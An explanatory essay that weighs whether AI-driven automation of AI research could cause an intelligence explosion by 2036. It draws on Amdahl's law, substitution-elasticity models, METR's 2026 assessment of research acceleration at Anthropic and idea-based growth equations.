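# Why AI that improves AI might not produce an intelligence explosion by 2036

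## The feedback loop and what would count as an explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help build better ones, which then give more help with the next generation. The idea is about sixty years old, but for most of that time it was speculation because no AI system could do much useful research. Language models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research. Some researchers expect this feedback to build into an "intelligence explosion", with many years' worth of progress in a single year. Others expect progress to speed up but then be limited by a shortage of something, such as computing power, time for experiments, good judgment about what to try, or reliable ways to check the results.

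*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) lists several ways AI can contribute to its own improvement: revising its own outputs, adapting the software around it while in use, training on data it generates, and conducting AI research. The debate about an explosion is mostly about AI that conducts research, because research produces the improvements to the next model.

### One turn of the loop

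Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company that makes the Claude models, divides the building of a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting what comes back and working out what to try next. One turn of the loop goes roughly like this:

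1. A team chooses a question, for example whether a model learns faster when its training text runs from easy to hard. People still make most of these choices. Anthropic reports that Claude remains well behind them at choosing goals.
2. The team designs an experiment: which small models to train, on what text, and what result would settle the matter. In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.
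3. Someone writes the code. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase.
4. The experiment runs on the company's chips.
5. Someone reads the result. An apparent gain may be real, or it may come from luck or a bug.
6. The team decides what to keep. A method that helps small models can fail on large ones, and the result of the April project did not carry over cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.
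7. The company trains its next model, using the improvements that survived.
8. Researchers put the new model to work on the next round of questions.

The feedback occurs at the last step. If the new model does any of the earlier work better or faster than the old one did, the model after it should arrive sooner or be stronger.

### Compute, efficiency and the measurement of capability

Computing power, or "compute", enters the loop in three places. One is the final training run of a new model (step 7), which uses training compute. More training compute generally makes the model more capable, which is why companies have kept building larger data centers.

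Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test research ideas (step 4). To do this, it may train many small models, and some large ones, that no customer ever uses.

Inference compute runs finished models, whether they are answering customers or doing research inside the company. Internal use has grown quickly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding work by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

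Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. Anthropic gives the example of a fourfold "compute multiplier," a discovery that lets 25 units of compute train a model that used to need 100 (quoted in Willison 2026). Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that accumulated algorithmic improvements cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

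In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the form behind many recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can mark each answer right or wrong without human review.

Judging whether progress is speeding up also requires a measure of capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, and 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the index but warn that it has flaws, as does every other measure of AI capability so far.

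### Good's argument and Yudkowsky's term

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) points out that this argument depends on repetition, which Good left implicit. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the one before.

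The hope of building a machine that improves itself is older than Good's paper. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) traces it to the agenda of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, and adds that by 2007 attempts to build a system that could learn and improve indefinitely had failed for half a century. Critics called the idea the "bootstrap fallacy".

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, coined, or at least popularized, the term "recursive self-improvement". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote of "recursive self-enhancement" and expected that AI might pass far beyond the human level very quickly. According to Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, by 2008 Yudkowsky had in mind a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on. Lermen notes that present systems have no special insight into their own workings, and that companies are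 now pursuing automated AI research. The difference affects speed, because automated researchers still have to run experiments and train a new model, whereas a program could in principle edit itself at once.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the possible outcomes with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Below one, a chain reaction dies away. At 1.0006, the figure the reactor reached, the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the physicists shut it down. Yudkowsky asked what the equivalent number might be when intelligence is used to improve intelligence, and sketched three answers. In a "fizzle", each improvement makes the next one so much harder that the gains soon run out. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of a world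 economy that still does most of the work. In an "explosion", an AI puts its gains to use quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky used the reactor only to explain the question and said explicitly that it was not evidence about AI.

### Four claims that people often merge

The term "recursive self-improvement" now covers very different ideas. METR (2026), a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI, found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI progress, while others reserve it for runaway growth or full autonomy. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark distinguishing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI labs become more and more productive. Headlines tend to omit these distinctions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported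 Clark's forecast of a 60% or higher chance that an AI will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 under the words "Intelligence explosion". The forecast is about automation and does not cover how fast progress would be afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues set out separate definitions to deal with this confusion. The table below follows theirs, with a looser sense of "explosion" added.

| Claim | Meaning | What it leaves open |
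|---|---|---|
| AI helps AI research | Today's AI is one of the inputs to tomorrow's AI. Most technologies arguably have some feedback of this kind. | How strong the feedback is |
| AI can do all AI research | AI makes improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, on its own and at equal cost. | Whether improvements become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them |
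| Progress accelerates by itself | AI progress keeps speeding up even if human staff, compute and other outside inputs stop growing. | How steep the acceleration is and how long it lasts |
| Progress explodes | Strict sense: capabilities reach infinity in a finite time. Looser sense: many years of progress, at the earlier pace, fit into a year or less. | How far capabilities go before something stops them |

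Each generation of AI can speed up research on the next without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose AI assistance makes research 40% faster, the better models that result add another 20 percentage points, and the models after those add 10. If the gains keep halving, research never reaches 1.8 times its original speed.

Full automation does not guarantee an explosion, although Good assumed it did. Suppose a company replaces all its researchers with AI systems that do the same work at the same cost. Research would at first move exactly as fast as before. It would accelerate only if the improvements these systems find raise their successors' productivity enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding more. Cunningham and colleagues correct Good on this point, arguing that an explosion may not follow if there are diminishing returns or a bottleneck somewhere in the loop. Their rough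 calculation puts the current feedback below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration, though it is rising.

Acceleration also does not require people to leave the process. Anthropic thinks AI development is probably heading for a period in which efficiency gains compound while people still set the directions and judge the results. Even if AI could do all the research, slow adoption or regulation might keep people in their jobs.

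Acceleration also might not lead to an explosion, because the feedback can weaken over time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs a model on its chips. If that code already runs at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its efficiency, however capable the AI becomes. A burst of gains from such work would look like the start of an explosion and then end. AI might also get rapidly better at optimizing AI programs but improve much less at other useful work.

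Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects an explosion in the strict sense, with a real quantity reaching infinity. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity. The looser sense is more useful for forecasting. It is close to that of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whom Cunningham quotes describing "multiple years of AI progress compressed into a single year".

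### Whose self-improvement?

Salvaggio raises a different objection, which starts from the word "self". What a system can do depends on where one draws its boundary, and something has to supply the signal that identifies which changes are improvements, then change that signal when it stops being useful. Salvaggio draws on Chen and colleagues, who treat every improvement loop as a claim that "some signal can substitute for human judgment". Salvaggio expects a loop without outside redirection to behave like a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, with the same sound going round until it breaks up into noise. Adding more AI agents may not help much, since they are copies with the same training and bring little variety.

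Today the boundary has to include much more than the model. People choose the problems, write the scoring rules and produce much of the training data, and companies raise the money for the chips. The objection therefore seriously weakens the idea of a program that improves itself alone. It weakens the case for acceleration less, because a loop that runs through a company can still speed up. Cunningham and colleagues model such a path, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. But the objection still applies to *self-sustaining* acceleration, which by definition has to continue when staff and compute stop growing, so a loop that needs more people or chips at every turn doesn't qualify.

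### What "by 2036" asks

The question is whether an explosion, in the looser sense, will have happened by the end of 2036, ten years from December 2026. The answer would still be "no" if an explosion came in 2045, or if an acceleration began in 2035 but had not yet produced many years of progress in a single year. A succession of bottlenecks could delay an explosion past 2036 even if none of them lasted the whole decade.

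The ECI gives a rough idea of how fast progress would have to be in an explosion. The 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took at most nineteen months, a pace of at least ten points a year. If "many years" of progress means only five, an explosion would have to bring at least fifty points in one year.

The world could still change very fast without an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues put the growth of algorithmic efficiency at a factor of three per year. Ten more years at that constant rate would multiply efficiency by about 59,000 without the growth rate ever rising. Training compute has also grown by a factor of four to five per year since 2010. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI capabilities stay at their mid-2026 level.

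AI progress can also speed up without starting an explosion. Anthropic reports that the length of task AI models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously. But AI companies were rapidly adding staff and chips over the same period, so we can't tell from this figure what would happen if that growth stopped.

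The loop could be held back at several points:

- Code is only one part of the work. When AI speeds it up, the slower parts set the pace, and at Anthropic human review of code has already become a bottleneck.
- Improvements may become harder to find, so that each generation of AI researchers has to do more work for the same gain.
- Experiments need chips and time, however quickly an AI can design them.
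- Choosing questions, interpreting results and giving up on dead ends all take research judgment, where Anthropic still sees people ahead.
- Mistakes that nobody catches at one turn of the loop can carry over into the next.
- Training that relies on automatic scoring may leave models weak at work that no program can score.
- Chips and data centers depend on money, electricity and political consent, which better algorithms do not supply directly.

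## Why far more code brings a smaller gain in progress

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, according to the company's securities filing, which Infobae covered in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about how to explain the gap between these two increases.

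The gain in progress is smaller partly because the first number overstates what engineers get done. In the second quarter the figure was 8, and Anthropic called even that "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures quantity over quality. A model may use more lines than a person would for the same job, and when code takes little effort to produce, people ask for programs that nobody would have bothered to write before. If the company counted the same way both times, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. METR's public estimates of progress show no jump of that size.

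The other part is that writing code is only some of what researchers do.

### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl made a point about machines with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest of the program limits how fast the whole can run. The same arithmetic applies to any job with several parts. If a part that used to take a fraction *p* of the time becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

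1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Suppose a researcher works a ten-hour day and spends 30% of it writing code. If coding becomes 45 times faster, those three hours shrink to four minutes. The other seven hours don't change, so the day's work takes seven hours and four minutes, and research goes 1.4 times as fast. If coding had filled 60% of the day, the same work would take four hours and eight minutes, and research would go 2.4 times as fast.

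Even infinitely fast coding would make the first researcher only 1.43 times as fast and the second 2.5 times as fast. Most of that gain would come from the first 8-fold speedup in coding, which would bring them to 1.36 and 2.1 times their old speed. Going from 8 to 45 times would add little. For a 45-fold speedup in coding alone to double the pace of research, coding must originally have taken up about 51% of the time.

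Writing 45 times as much code is different from coding 45 times faster, but this calculation treats them as the same. If every finding needed a fixed amount of code, a lab whose research sped up 1.4 times would also write 1.4 times as much code, and its engineers would spend the time they saved on other work. Anthropic's engineers are instead producing far more code for each unit of progress. Either much of that code is worth little, or it is replacing other work researchers used to do.

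Some evidence suggests that researchers are trying more ideas partly in place of thinking hard about which ones to try. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher told METR in an interview that coding up a single idea once took a day or two, so some experiments never happened. With AI's help, people now test many more of their ideas.

METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) reasoned in the opposite direction, estimating research output from the amount of code. Kwa assumed that each line was as good as one written before 2025, and no wordier. Under every standard economic model Kwa considered, eight times as much code would then imply that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion, which depends heavily on the assumption about the quality of the lines. Anthropic itself urges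 caution about that assumption.

### When one task can stand in for another

How much AI can speed up research therefore depends on how easily plentiful work of one kind can make up for scarce work of another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this by dividing research into many tasks. AI can do a share of them, α, and only people can do the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the tasks can replace one another. When one kind of work becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, a lab that wants the most research for its money uses σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, research needs the tasks in fixed proportions, so doubling the work AI does without adding human work produces no more research.

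However much AI labor a lab has, its research capacity in this model can never exceed

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

times what its human staff could do alone.

Suppose research follows the fixed recipe, and 100 researchers cover 100 tasks of equal size, one person to each. AI takes over 90 of the tasks, and the 100 people move to the ten that remain. Each of those now has ten people on it, so research can go at most ten times as fast, however quickly the AI works, which is Amdahl's limit again.

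With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses as a baseline, the ceiling for the same 90% is about 370 times. The lab can now compensate for slow human work by doing far more of everything else. The formula gives these ceilings for other values:

| Share of tasks AI can do | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 8 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 10 times | 220 times |
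| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 370 times | 760,000 times |

All of the columns lie within the range that Tadepalli considers possible. Two people could agree completely about what AI can do today and still differ by a factor of tens of thousands about how much it could speed up research. σ has this much influence because it is in the exponent, which grows without limit as σ approaches 1, so the ceiling disappears.

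None of this rests on a direct measurement of σ. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by Epoch AI. Similar growth models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor in the whole economy. An economy-wide figure might be a poor guide to AI research, which depends on experiments and the people who interpret them. The right value might also depend on the time span. Over a month, a lab mostly has to keep working as it already does, but over several years it can reorganize its research around whatever AI does cheaply.

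Reaching the ceiling would also take unlimited AI labor, so it is far from a forecast. If a lab had the equivalent of 100 AI researchers for each human one, with 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's equations would give a speed-up of about 68 times. σ has less influence on whether progress runs away. Tadepalli finds that the efficiency of AI labor is usually the tighter constraint there.

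The share of tasks automated, α, is also rising. Tadepalli estimates it from time horizons, the lengths of task that models can complete, and from the distribution of lengths among METR's test tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. A lab that starts with 60% of its tasks automated would reach 84% after one doubling, and its fixed-recipe ceiling would rise from 2.5 times to about 6. If that is right, the limit set by Amdahl's law keeps rising as time horizons grow. But the method assumes that a task's length determines how hard it is for AI. A model that can program for days may still be unable to decide when to abandon a line of research, even if an experienced person could decide in ten minutes.

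Anthropic has tried to measure the automated share more directly. According to Tadepalli, Favaro and Wright (2026) sorted the company's model research and development into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

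If the true value of α were 26%, the ceiling would be 1.35 times with a fixed recipe and about 2.2 times at σ = 0.61. The comparison is rough because Claude may be able to do tasks it does not yet lead, and it helps people with many other tasks.

### Self-reports and trials

One way to estimate the gain without relying on theory is to ask researchers how much more they get done. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to vote on how much the company's most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about 12 times, according to Brinsa. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

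METR has particular reason to distrust such answers because of a trial it ran in 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The AI tools of early 2025 made them about 20% slower, although they thought the tools had made them faster. The result is weak evidence of how AI affects developers now, but it is still a good reason to check people's impressions of their own speed.

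METR started a newer trial in August 2025 to test how AI affects developers' productivity, with more developers and the latest tools, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the data. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. Those developers probably gain the most from it, so leaving them out makes the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who volunteered. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once, which made it unclear how much time they spent on each task.

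The trial became unreliable partly because AI had become so useful, and repeating it inside a leading AI company seems very difficult.

In a survey METR published in May 2026, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR had expected this difference because people can do many quick tasks that are not worth much. Respondents retrospectively estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. METR saw reasons to doubt that even these gains were as large as reported.

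The same month, METR criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report. The sample was small and the questions were coarse, and METR thought the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The meaning of "4 times" or "12 times" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a demanding definition, in which AI gives a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if a company would be equally happy keeping its AI or losing it and having its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings, thinking and writing. Anthropic reported a fourfold gain from its Mythos model in spring 2026, but Redwood's author thought it very unlikely that the company had reached that standard. An emoji vote about one's own work probably measures a much looser kind of speedup.

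### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The alternative is to check whether the models themselves are improving faster. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published the result on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

METR's work took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free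 use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup of around 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly scores rose before and after October 2025 and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes models that Anthropic never released, which METR dated from the day most employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with public models alone, one could still argue that scores jumped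 once when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change in pace.

The confidence interval reflects uncertainty in each model's score, but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranged from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across the benchmark tasks. Brinsa notes that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

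METR also repeated the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. It offered two possible explanations for the difference. If Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, they would exaggerate the later rise, and the true figure is closer to 1.4. If Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, 1.9 may be more accurate for Anthropic.

METR then asked how much of the acceleration AI had caused. It was confident that training compute had not grown faster. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's researchers had not reached a consensus, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI still mostly helped people do research and could not yet make highly significant contributions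 on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although staff told METR of "signs of life".

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is serious evidence against the view that research is a fixed recipe already close to its limit. However, the finding covers only one of the ten years to 2036, and outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks.

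Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it listed what it had seen but could not describe. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of the case, more than METR thought ideal.

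Some of the redacted material may not favor skeptics. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but less than a doubling. A private version of its report put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that it might plausibly be past 2. Using figures from that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

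The size of the estimate surprised people who had followed the question closely. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project, known for the fast-moving AI 2027 scenario, now reads METR's figures as an AI-caused acceleration of 1.7 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Even the most aggressive of its August models had implied less than a 4% chance of that by November.

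### Other reasons the curve might have bent

A faster rise in benchmark scores can have more than one cause. The most interesting rival explanation is in a comment that nostalgebraist posted after METR's assessment came out, in the LessWrong thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). Across the industry, scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when companies introduced "reasoning" models, which they train with large amounts of reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. That acceleration reflected OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores did not speed up until late 2025, when they did so by about the same factor.

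Each company has therefore sped up once. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace on top of the gain from reasoning models, one might expect its trend to have bent twice, reaching about four times the original slope. nostalgebraist suggests that the 2025 bend may simply be the speed-up from reasoning models, which came later at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Nobody credited AI coding agents for the 2024 bend, because the agents were not good enough then.

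This explanation would also account for part of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. If other companies had their burst earlier, including them makes the period before October 2025 look faster and the change after it smaller. METR agrees that factors other than AI probably mattered a good deal in late 2025, but disagrees about why the faster pace has continued. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so the public cannot weigh them against a late gain from reinforcement learning. Someone without access to that evidence could reasonably hold a lower figure than 80%.

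A second possibility is a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a rise 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that the scores also fit this pattern. dprkay accepts METR's argument against a jump with no lasting change in pace. But a jump that comes from moving to a new and stronger family of models need not happen again next year, whereas a steeper rise keeps adding to the lead.

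Neither objection makes the acceleration disappear. They make it more likely that AI's contribution is toward the lower end of METR's range.

### Working back from progress to labor

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers must be getting roughly ten times as much work done, according to a three-step calculation by Ajeya Cotra in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

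1. Models improve through more training compute and through better algorithms. Training compute did not speed up, so algorithms had to supply the whole acceleration. If compute had been providing half of the earlier progress, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it had been providing a third, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.
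2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor combined with compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery depends on the square root of labor times compute. If only labor increases, it has to increase by the *square* of the desired gain, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months at the higher pace, each further improvement takes more work, so today's uplift has to be larger than the one that started the acceleration. Cotra puts it at about 10 times and stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

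Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would get in one another's way.

The answer is very sensitive to the first number, the estimated acceleration. The table applies the first two steps to different estimates of it, leaving out the adjustment for harder ideas. The estimates include METR's low and high figures, the result for all developers, and Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7.

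| Acceleration of overall progress due to AI | Labor uplift if compute supplied a third of earlier progress | Labor uplift if compute supplied half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2.1 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 4.2 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 6.3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 16 times | 25 times |

If the result for all developers is closer to the truth, Anthropic's researchers are getting about three times as much done, which is close to what people told METR in its survey about speed. METR would not be surprised by any figure from about 2 to 25.

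Cotra's second step needs as much scrutiny. Its equal weights for labor and compute are a convenient assumption. If labor had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, algorithms could improve 2.5 times as fast with only 3.7 times the labor. With the weights reversed, that would take 21 times the labor. The square-root formula also sets σ between labor and compute to 1, which means that enough labor can always make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is instead 0.61, Tadepalli's figure, and the weights stay equal, the same 2.5-fold gain takes about 30 times the labor, and no amount of labor can produce a threefold gain.

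A stronger bottleneck therefore raises Cotra's estimate, because the calculation starts from progress that has already happened. The more other inputs hold researchers back, the more extra work they must have done to achieve that progress. Anyone who finds a thirtyfold uplift absurd has to conclude either that labor replaces compute more easily than σ = 0.61 implies or that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses, both of which are plausible.

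The calculation also leaves out inputs that may have grown unusually fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the share of chips used for experiments could still have grown. Cotra assumes the human workforce kept growing at roughly its old rate, but at least one Anthropic researcher credited hiring above all.

Cotra finds support in the Slack polls, where the figure of 12 times is surprisingly close to 10. This agreement is weak evidence, because METR's trial and surveys both suggest that people overestimate how much AI helps them, and the poll asked about individual work, which may include a lot that never affects a model. The share of work that is automated is a better cross-check, but it fits less well. With a fixed recipe, a tenfold uplift means that AI does 90% of the tasks. At σ = 0.61 the share could be as low as 59%, but only with unlimited AI labor. Anthropic estimated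 that Claude led 26% of tasks in August. Claude's help on the remaining 74%, together with whatever changed between August and October, would have to account for most of the difference.

A tenfold uplift is possible, but three to six times fits more of the evidence. Even that is much more than the twofold gain in progress. As Lifland and colleagues emphasize, speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is a much bigger achievement than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

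### Friction

The gain shrinks at every stage between writing code and producing a better model. Anthropic's engineers produce 45 times as much code, its researchers get perhaps three to ten times as much done, its algorithms improve two or three times as fast, and its models improve about twice as fast. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert uses the phrase "lossy self-improvement" for a loop in which AI does more and more of the work of building AI, but friction reduces the gain at each turn.

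The usual reply is that this much friction has not prevented an acceleration so far. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the doubling rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but that compute could still become the limit later.

The loss at each stage can also shrink as AI takes on more of the work. Suppose AI always does its share of research 45 times as fast as people, but that share grows. Research as a whole runs 2.4 times as fast when AI does 60% of the work, 4.6 times at 80%, and 8.3 times at 90%. Each additional percentage point adds more speed than the one before, so a modest gain today is weak evidence that the gain will still be modest in 2030. The friction Lambert describes keeps progress steady only if AI remains bad at the parts of research it does badly now, or if something outside research, such as the supply of chips, becomes the limit.

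Even if a lab automates every task, it can only make progress if there are discoveries left to make. Tadepalli describes a model by Cunningham and Shetty (2026) that compares research to picking apples, with AI able to reach only up to a certain height. Cheap AI labor would very quickly make the discoveries within reach. After that, the pace would depend on how much further each new generation of AI could reach, and on how many discoveries were there.

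## Diminishing returns and the condition for runaway progress

Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, and they can make each one only once. Tadepalli gives two examples from AI. Labs got an easy gain by removing duplicated text from their training data, and another by correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. After that, they had to look for less obvious improvements.

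In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared how fast technologies improved with how many people were working on them. Their most famous case is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Each doubling came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study as evidence that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep growing at a stable rate.

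AI that does AI research would face the same problem, but its research capacity would also grow as it improved. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses a toy model to show how these two effects compete. In the model, a fixed set of chips at first runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the AI's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

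Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before: 2, then 6, then 18. The doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, so progress keeps slowing. Now suppose the number of papers needed grows by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and the model predicts infinitely many of them within eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if they get harder faster than the research workforce grows.

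### The growth equation

Economists usually describe this with an equation based on work by Charles Jones in 1995. In Tadepalli's notation it is

Ȧ = δ R^λ A^(1−β).

A is the level of AI technology, and Ȧ ("A-dot") is how quickly that level rises. The other symbols are:

- R is research effort, whether it comes from people, AI or both.
- λ accounts for duplicated work. At λ = 1, doubling R doubles the rate of progress. At λ = 0.7 it adds only 62%, because some researchers repeat what others are doing. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI agents to have this problem too, with more agents bringing more repetition.
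- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δR^λ/A^β. If β is 1, doubling A halves the growth rate unless research effort rises to compensate. If a lab with a fixed staff took a year to double A the first time, it would need two years for the second doubling and four for the third. It would get about three and a half doublings in ten years. AI has progressed more steadily than that, but labs have also kept hiring people and buying chips.

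The long-run growth of A depends on the total power of A on the right-hand side of the equation. If the power is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If it is exactly 1, A grows by a constant percentage each year. If it is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. Without feedback from AI, the power is 1 − β. Studies of software and AI algorithms, like those of older industries, have found this value to be below 1, so progress slows when research effort stops growing.

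Feedback raises the power. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort rises by η% whenever A rises by 1%. R is then proportional to A^η, and the equation becomes

Ȧ = constant × A^(1−β+λη).

Progress slows if λη is less than β, stays steady if they are equal, and accelerates if λη is greater. It is convenient to combine the three parameters into one number, the returns to research:

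r = λη/β.

The parameter r is the number of times research capacity doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1.

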